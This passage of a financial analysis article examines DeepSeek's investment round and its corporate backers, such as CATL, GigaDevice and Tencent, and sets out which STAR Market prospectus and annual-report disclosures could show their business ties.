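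CATL has also bought access elsewhere for much less. In 2021 it paid 770 million yuan to become the second-largest shareholder in the carmaker Avatr. Its October investment in DeepSeek cost 13 times as much, equal to about a seventh of the 70.3 billion yuan of long-term equity investments on its books at the end of June.

GigaDevice's investment is also large by its own standards. In 2024 it paid 316 million yuan for control of Suzhou Saixin, which makes protection chips for lithium batteries, and it has put nearly five times as much into a quarter of one per cent of DeepSeek. It may have invested more than the register shows. It supplied 27% of one earlier Shixi fund and 26% of another, and if it also provided about a quarter of the Shixi money in Chengyan, its total investment would be about 2.4 billion yuan, or 13% of its cash.

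However, the sums are a poor guide to how much each investor wanted the shares, because DeepSeek seems to have offered them in standard amounts. CATL's three funds together hold the same percentage of Chengyan as Tencent, to four decimal places. China Telecom, vivo, Midea, Meituan and two venture capital firms each put in 3 billion yuan. A telecom operator and an air-conditioner maker are unlikely to have chosen the same figure independently, and some of these investors may have asked for more.

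### The documents that could decide these points

If DeepSeek applies to list on the STAR Market, its prospectus will cover three financial years. Chinese rules require the prospectus to state what percentage of the company's sales went to its five largest customers and what percentage of its purchases came from its five largest suppliers. The company must name a customer or supplier that, for example, accounts for more than half of the total, has just entered the top five, or is one of a few on which the company depends heavily. Many companies name all five anyway.

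The customer list would be a good test of the platform view because DeepSeek's revenue is still small. A shareholder that spent 10 million yuan a month on DeepSeek's services would have provided about 15% of DeepSeek's revenue in the first seven months of 2026, and would very probably be among its five largest customers. However, Tencent could use the models heavily without appearing on the list, because it runs them on its own servers.

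CATL is unlikely to appear on the supplier list even if it wins orders, because its battery sales would be small beside the billions of yuan that DeepSeek spends on servers. CXMT's memory would be hidden inside servers that DeepSeek buys from other companies, and the sellers of Nvidia hardware may be little-known dealers. A large hosting contract with China Mobile would be easier to spot.

DeepSeek can also ask to leave out trade secrets. It would have a strong reason to ask this for its Nvidia purchases, because naming the sellers publicly could expose them to American penalties.

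DeepSeek might not have to report its dealings with any of the 31 partners in the section on related-party transactions, which covers business with owners, managers and companies connected to them. The STAR Market's rules generally count a company as a related party if it directly holds at least 5% of the shares. Tencent owns about 4.0% of DeepSeek and CATL about 2.8%, both through partnerships. However, the exchange can treat a company as a related party regardless of legal form if it thinks the relationship is close enough to matter.

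Another rule requires a company applying to list to state why anyone who became a shareholder in the previous twelve months invested, what price they paid and the basis for that price. DeepSeek would therefore have to confirm the price of the second round. The stated reason may reveal less, because prospectuses usually give a standard phrase about confidence in the company's prospects, and DeepSeek's new direct shareholder is Chengyan, the vehicle through which the companies invested. However, the exchange often asks about the partners in such vehicles and publishes the written answers.

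The prospectus could appear some time after DeepSeek first approaches the exchange, because since 2025 the STAR Market has let some technology companies have their documents reviewed privately before they formally apply. CXMT used this procedure for its listing.

Some of the investors' 2026 reports will come sooner, because companies listed in mainland China must publish theirs by the end of April 2027. These should show how CATL and GigaDevice valued their stakes, and perhaps how CATL and its chairman divided the 10 billion. They are less likely to reveal trade with DeepSeek, because it would be tiny compared with CATL's or China Mobile's total sales. Tencent has to disclose even less, because Hong Kong's rules require details of an individual investment only if it makes up at least 5% of a company's total assets.

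Accounts to December 2026 would in any case cover only about two months of business after the second round. The first full year in which DeepSeek could do business with all of its new shareholders is 2027, and if it has listed by then, it will have to publish its 2027 annual report by the end of April 2028.
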